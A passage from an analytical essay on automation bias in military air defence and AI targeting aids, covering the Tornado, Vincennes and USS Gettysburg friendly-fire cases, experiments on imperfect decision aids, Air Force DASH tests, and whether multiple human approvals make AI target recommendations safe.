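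Auto GCAS avoids false alarms by waiting until almost the last safe moment, but a missile crew can't copy this exactly. If the threat is real, the crew is its target and may lose the chance of a second shot by waiting.

Even so, automation bias may have played some part. A crew trained to trust the system may have checked the track's speed and height less carefully than it would have checked those of an unlabelled dot, but the Board did not establish which readings each operator looked at. A fair test would show experienced crews the same track with and without the missile symbol, give them the same minute to decide, and compare how many fired. Without such a comparison, the Tornado case is much better evidence that the system misclassified the track and that doctrine taught crews to trust it than that the crew's decision process was faulty.

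Less information is available about the other fatal case, in early April 2003, when a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Kahn and colleagues discuss it together with the Tornado but do not reconstruct what the battery's operators saw or how long they had.

In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, attributed Patriot's friendly-fire incidents to a chain of human and machine failures. The board criticised the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software as badly suited to the mission.

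Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, so the system fired unless somebody stopped it. But in some of the 2003 incidents it was in a semi-automatic mode that required human approval, and a person approved firing on a wrongly identified track.

Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who argued that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system". That is a little unfair to the crew in the Tornado case. The British Board considered them fully trained, and they had completed the Army's training, but it prepared them poorly for a false alarm.

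### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how organisations can encourage or discourage reliance on similar technology.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine |
| Picks out threats for a person to engage | Semiautomatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine |
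| Can identify tracks automatically | Yes | Yes |
| Practice described in documents | Automatic engagement by default | Several sailors help to identify a track, even if the system is doing so too |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A manual warned that IFF might not be working |

The Navy's approach seems more likely to encourage a cross-check. When several sailors examine a track, one may find something another missed, unless they all use the same faulty signal.

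However, the Navy's warning about IFF would not necessarily make a crew hold fire. The 1991 training manual told sailors who got no reply to have as many aircraft as possible look at the contact, but to assume it was an enemy if time was short. A crew following that advice would doubt the IFF system and still treat a silent aircraft as hostile. With no other aircraft nearby and a minute to decide, an Aegis crew might have fired on the Tornado too.

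Aegis can also remove tracks from the display when they look like errors, such as reflections from bad weather. This reduces clutter, but if it removed a real aircraft, nothing on the screen would prompt the sailors to investigate. Asking them to be sceptical of the classifications they can see would not help with that omission error.

The comparison can't show which service makes fewer mistakes. Ships and ground batteries have different missions, crews and communications, and a fair count would need to include every time each system misidentified something. The documents also show what the services told people to do, which may differ from what crews did in combat.

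### The airliner that was climbing

In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and had shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew had reported that it was descending.

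Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. They don't explain whether the display labelled it as civilian or only showed information consistent with an airliner. A label would have been much harder to overlook. The altitude is clearer evidence of human error, because climbing and descending are opposites and the system's information was correct.

This makes the Vincennes a poor example of automation bias, because the crew would have done better to accept what the system showed. Kahn and colleagues present it as a case of bias against automation, but their evidence does not fully support that. A person can trust a display completely and still misread it, as some of the Berlin students did with readings they had just opened.

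Expectation could explain both mistakes. In Berlin it came from the automated diagnosis, and on the Vincennes from people and events. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. A crew that expects an attacking fighter may misread a climb as a descent, even with the correct altitude reading in front of them.

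A larger crew can also spread a misreading. Once someone announces that an aircraft is descending, the others may use the announcement instead of checking for themselves, much as Cymek's second inspectors relied on a partner's ratings. This can happen without anyone loafing, because a captain directing a battle can't read every display and has to rely on what people say.

Teaching the crew to be more suspicious of Aegis would not have fixed the problem and might have made it worse. Calling out numbers before conclusions, as suggested earlier for engine gauges, is a more promising remedy. An operator could read the altitude aloud twice, a few seconds apart. If the numbers were 7,500 feet and then 8,000 feet, anyone listening could tell that the aircraft was climbing, even if the operator then said "descending". This is an inference from the cockpit and laboratory studies, none of which tested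 it on an air defence crew.

### The Gettysburg and its returning jets

Kahn and colleagues published their comparison in November 2024. The next month, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking ships there. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The ship fired at a second F/A-18 about a minute later, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. Both jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman.

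The Navy investigated and released a heavily redacted report a year later. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), the investigators found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology. This is the most direct official evidence of over-reliance among the air defence cases. The Navy's preference for human judgement did not protect this crew, though one incident can't show how well that preference works in general.

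The crew's errors began before they mistook the two jets for missiles. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. A person or a system had tagged the jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship's IFF and its Link 16 network, which shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening.

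The sailors on duty did not know that the IFF wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. In some earlier faults, old IFF information had stayed on the display. An old reading can be worse than a blank screen, because it gives the operator no sign that anything is missing.

A crew that doesn't know its IFF system is broken can misread a missing reply, because the display may look the same as when the system is working. Suppose a working system gets a reply from 98 out of 100 friendly aircraft and never gets one from an enemy missile. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely with a missile as with a friendly aircraft, so it is strong evidence of a threat. If the ship's IFF is broken, it gets no reply from either one, and the lack of a reply is no evidence of a threat.

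A sailor who believed the IFF was working could reason correctly and still reach a disastrous conclusion. This resembles an omission error, because the system did not identify the jets as friendly and people assumed that no friendly aircraft were there. But if nobody had told the sailor about the fault, it would be wrong to blame everything that followed on the sailor's inattention.

Other systems that could have corrected the picture were also limited. TWZ reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. An early warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble. So the crew had fewer independent sources than one might expect from the number of systems.

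The investigators still judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". In the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, the Patriot crew followed their rules and had little evidence against the classification. The public version doesn't list everything the captain could have used. Information that investigators can assemble over months may also have been scattered around the ship when he had to decide. They found that his team could not help him regain his understanding of the situation.

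U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the reasons the jets came under fire. Forceful backup means that crew members watch for one another's mistakes and challenge them firmly. The operations room was full of people who could have done this.

Breaking Defense reports failures both in spotting warning signs and in voicing concerns, which need different remedies. A sailor who saw no reason for doubt needs better information, while one who saw a reason but kept quiet needs a way to interrupt a captain. The public findings don't show how many people were in each position.

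Some people outside the cruiser did realise what was happening. At about the time of the shooting, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly aircraft symbols on what others had taken for a missile, and somebody radioed, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so only a very fast order could have prevented the shot at the second jet. But the delay could still have mattered, because the Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet, though it did not fire on it.

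The ship and the carrier group had little practice working together. TWZ reports that the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. It had returned to the Red Sea only a few days before the shootdown, and its crew had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. The captain was surprised to learn that strike aircraft had a new task, defending the ships, and called his superiors to object. A crew in that position is less likely to recognise a friendly jet from its place in the plan, one of the few checks that do not depend on IFF.

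Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing problems in Aegis and begun 15 training initiatives. It also found the IFF problem on other ships. If those crews all believe their IFF is working, adding another sailor to each operations room will not correct that belief. A display could instead show when the ship last received an IFF reply from a known friendly aircraft. If that was 40 minutes ago, the crew would have a reason to call the carrier before treating an aircraft that doesn't reply as a threat.

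### Losses over and in Kuwait in 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses. Early accounts suggested that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, describes later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have fired the missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

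Those reports rely on unnamed sources and don't establish what the Kuwaiti pilot saw, whether the F-15Es answered an IFF query or who gave permission to fire, so the case can't yet count as evidence for or against automation bias.

A drone strike the day before killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to an Army review covered in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the soldiers had taken shelter that morning, then returned to work after an "all clear". The drone hit their command post about 20 minutes later. No alarm had sounded, and the Army found that radar had not detected the drone.

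The soldiers relied on a warning system's silence, but nothing in the review suggests that they or the radar operators ignored a visible sign of the drone. If the drone never appeared on a display, watching that display more carefully would not have revealed it. Someone would have needed to see or hear the drone itself, as a loadmaster at a window might see smoke that no engine sensor has detected.

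## Applying the cockpit findings to targeting aids

An air defence crew reacts to something already on its screen, whereas targeting staff choose what to attack. Some targeting staff now use software that finds targets, ranks them and suggests how to strike them. People still have to approve the suggestions, but a suggested target is much harder to cross-check than an engine fire alert. Most experiments on such aids tested students or members of the public, although one recent study tested army cadets.

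### From sensor data to a recommendation

Suppose a drone films a long vehicle under netting in an orchard. One program compares the video with radar images and radio intercepts, labels the vehicle a missile launcher with 87% confidence, and puts it third on a list of targets. Another program matches the target with a weapon, such as a bomb on a nearby aircraft. A third recommends a course of action, which might be to strike now and send a second drone to look for more launchers.

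A pilot who doubts a fire alert can read four gauges in a few seconds. The evidence about the vehicle may consist of hours of video and thousands of radio messages, and an analyst who reviewed all of it might still not know whether the vehicle was a launcher or farm machinery.

Targeting staff may never find out that their aid made a mistake. A mechanic can inspect an engine after landing, but video of a burning wreck may not show what the vehicle was. The Berlin students who had experienced missed alarms in training were more likely to notice the next one, and staff who don't learn about their aid's mistakes can't benefit in this way.

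A ranked list can also cause omission errors. If the staff have time to examine only the first 20 of 500 vehicles, and the real launcher is ranked 60th, nobody will look at it, even if all the software's information about the first 20 is correct.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes several systems that armed forces already use. With the US Maven Smart System, 20 people performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively in the 2026 war with Iran. Ukraine's Delta combines data from battlefield sensors, and Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza.

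Early reports claimed that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think this was probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much confidence its commanders required. If so, commanders made an important decision before any operator saw a name, because accepting a lower level of confidence sends more wrong names to the people who approve them.

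### Wrong advice in a simulated battle

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 volunteers to choose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should attack it. An automated aid was right 60% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended what to do.

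Participants chose less accurately when the aid's advice was wrong than they did without the aid. The drop in accuracy was largest when the more reliable aid made a specific recommendation. This fits the experiments on complacency, and a specific recommendation also leaves people less to work out for themselves.

In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) used a task of this kind with 100 young adults. Participants had ten seconds to pair the most dangerous enemy unit with an artillery unit, following fixed rules about distance. They could click a button to see the distances behind the aid's recommendation. The figures below are averages of the study's two equal-sized groups.

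| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No aid | 83.2% |
| Aid that was always right | 93.8% |
| Aid that was right 80% of the time | 88.8% |

The imperfect aid therefore helped overall. If participants did as well with its correct advice as with the perfect aid, they must have been right only about 69% of the time when its advice was wrong. By the same calculation, people would do equally well with no aid and with one that was right about 58% of the time. The true break-even accuracy is probably higher, because everyone did the unaided trials first and had more practice by the time they used the aid.

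The researchers chose the two groups by their genes. The group that more often clicked to see the distances also made fewer errors when the advice was wrong. This is consistent with checking being useful, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

Average accuracy can be a misleading measure for real targets. Every red unit on the participants' map was an enemy, so a mistake meant attacking a less dangerous enemy or choosing the wrong artillery. If a vehicle in an orchard is actually farm machinery, a mistake could kill the people working there. A commander might reasonably refuse an aid that improved average accuracy but made attacks on civilians more common.

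In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot who studies how people work with automation, argued that high levels of automation do not suit military command, where conditions keep changing and no aid can be perfectly reliable. She thought they suited rigid tasks in which failures are rare. She reported signs of automation bias among people using an aid that recommended a single way to redirect missiles in flight.

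The difficulty with her advice is that staff need help most when they are short of time. They can reduce the risk by deciding which targets are really urgent, such as a launcher that may drive away within minutes, so that they don't rush the checks on targets that can wait, such as a bridge.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants, who were members of the public rather than operators, had to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail.

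After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant judged ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. As they predicted, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice rose from 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to 25% for those in the middle, then fell to 16% for those with the most.

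These differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would have gotten them about 50%. Somebody who is nearly guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The experimenters also couldn't assign people's prior experience with AI, so something else about experienced people may explain why they changed fewer answers.

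In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. This suggests that the military personnel who would perform the task do it differently from the public, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect.

The cadets also followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages appear to be out of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. An analysis of only the trials with wrong advice gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, which is a better measure of how often people follow an aid when it is wrong.

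The study also found that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure seems to overstate their distrust. The AI was right in about half the trials, so 45% of all trials would be about 90% of the trials in which it was right. The count probably includes many trials in which a person's first answer already matched the advice, so they had nothing to change.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and military decisions, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that this teaching may explain the cadets' advantage over the public. But West Point also selects its students, and the public did the task three years earlier, before most people had used tools such as ChatGPT. The analysis adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it can't separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between cadets and the public. A better test would randomly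 give some cadets the training before others.

The cadets were also more likely to change their answers when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The cadets' response to the testing description is encouraging, provided the description is accurate. A "well tested" label doesn't protect cadets from the adviser's mistakes about vehicles under netting if the tests didn't include such vehicles.

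The experiment measured only commission errors, because participants had no chance to miss something the aid failed to report. Each person also worked alone. None of these experiments compared a team with an individual, and none used a language model, which could write a plausible paragraph supporting a wrong target.

### More options than anyone can check

The US Air Force has tested newer aids with its own personnel in a series of experiments called DASH. The second, in the summer of 2025, used AI tools to "match effectors", which the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* describes as choosing the best available weapon for a target. According to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*, the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working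 without them.

The Air Force reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's. Checking 6,000 solutions at ten seconds each would take one person almost 17 hours. In practice, staff would look at a few options near the top of the list, so the software's ranking would determine which ones they checked.

In one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so one flaw caused at least two-thirds of the invalid ones. An operator who compared several of that tool's options might have found them reassuringly consistent because they shared the flaw.

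The third experiment, in September 2025, tested tools that recommend courses of action. People took about 19 minutes to produce their options, and only 48% were viable, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the options from the best of them were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds that Air Force training doesn't usually cover the scenario, which involved several services. People might do better on a more familiar problem.

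Even so, the gap is large, and if such a tool performed this well in combat, it would be hard to justify making staff work without it. But the figures measure how good the options were, not whether people could spot the bad ones. If 97 options in 100 are viable, a planner who checks them will usually find nothing wrong, as pilots do with a reliable engine monitor.

Errors may also be hard to recognise. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that tools in the Air Force's tests sometimes hallucinated, producing false but often plausible output. Staff can easily reject an option that sends an aircraft beyond its fuel range if they calculate the range, but this is much harder if the software also supplies a wrong fuel figure that makes the plan look possible.

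### Whether several approvals make a recommendation safe

Targeting staff can answer that no single operator has to catch every error. An intelligence analyst may confirm that the vehicle in the orchard is a launcher before a weapons officer chooses a bomb, a lawyer reviews the strike and a commander approves it. All four would have to miss a wrong recommendation for it to lead to a strike.

That argument is persuasive only if each of them could tell that the vehicle isn't a launcher. Suppose all four receive the same page, with a blurred photograph, the label "missile launcher" and the 87% confidence score. The weapons officer may check that the bomb would destroy a launcher, and the lawyer may check that a launcher is a lawful target. Both can do their jobs properly without asking whether the label is right. The commander then sees three approvals, but only the analyst has checked what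 the vehicle is.

Knowing that others will check can also reduce effort. In Cymek's inspection experiments, people who could see a partner's marks spent less time searching, although pairs still found more targets than individuals. An extra approval may help even if the second person relies partly on the first. But the inspectors saw the same images as their partners, so this benefit may not hold when the second person sees only a summary that leaves out necessary evidence.

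Some mistakes are also harder to spot than others, and those that reach a later approver are mostly the hard ones. Suppose half of an aid's wrong recommendations are obvious and half are subtle, and each approver, looking at the same summary, catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. One approver would catch half of all the errors. Three would let through about 36%, almost all of them subtle, even if nobody reduced their effort. If each approver instead caught half of the errors that reached them, only 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would get through.

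Now suppose there are only two approvers, and the second has a different source of information that reveals half of the errors of each kind. Together they would let through 25% of errors, fewer than the three who shared a summary. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the number of signatures is a poor measure of how safe a recommendation is.

Older targeting methods provided some of that variety. According to Breaking Defense (2020), photographs, radio transmissions and radar images used to go to different analysts, and several specialists had to work out whether inconclusive pieces of evidence pointed to the same target. Other specialists then matched the targets with weapons. AI can do much of this work far faster, but under the older methods an analyst who knew only the radio traffic could object that it didn't fit the photograph. If software combines the sources before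 anybody sees them, the people approving targets may never learn that the sources conflicted.

Defenders of successive approvals may reply that armed forces can restore this independence by giving each approver a separate role, separate data and a personal duty to object. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, recommends clear frameworks for human control and accountability in automated targeting. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also provides a legal basis for such duties, because it requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target isn't civilian. A lawyer with that duty has a reason to ask when somebody last looked at the vehicle, as well as whether launchers are lawful targets.

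This is a good reply, but separate roles and legal duties are unlikely to be enough without separate data. In the UK Post Office scandal, which a policy brief by Kahn and colleagues cites as an example of automation bias, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. A prosecution normally passes through investigators, lawyers and a court, all with different duties and strong reasons to get the facts right. Those safeguards failed repeatedly while people kept believing the computer's accounts.

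For the vehicle in the orchard, one analyst could watch the original video and write down what it shows before seeing the software's label. A second analyst could look only at the radio intercepts. The lawyer would receive both opinions, even if they disagreed, and the commander would see each person's approval alongside what that person had checked. The findings on sequential checks support hiding the label at first, but those experiments did not involve choosing military targets.

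More checks can also lead staff to reject correct recommendations or act on them too late. If each of four approvers independently rejects 5% of good recommendations, the staff will lose almost a fifth of them. The launcher may leave before the last approver has finished. Staff could reserve the full set of checks for targets where a mistake could kill civilians or friendly troops, and use fewer for an isolated radar that several sensors have identified.

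An experiment could compare these arrangements. Experienced targeting staff would review the same recommendations, some of them wrong. Some staff would work alone, some in a chain that shared one summary, and some in a chain where each person had different data. The researchers would count the wrong targets each group approved and the right ones it rejected, and time the reviews. They would also need to include targets that the aid had left off its list, because an omitted target would not start a chain of approvals.
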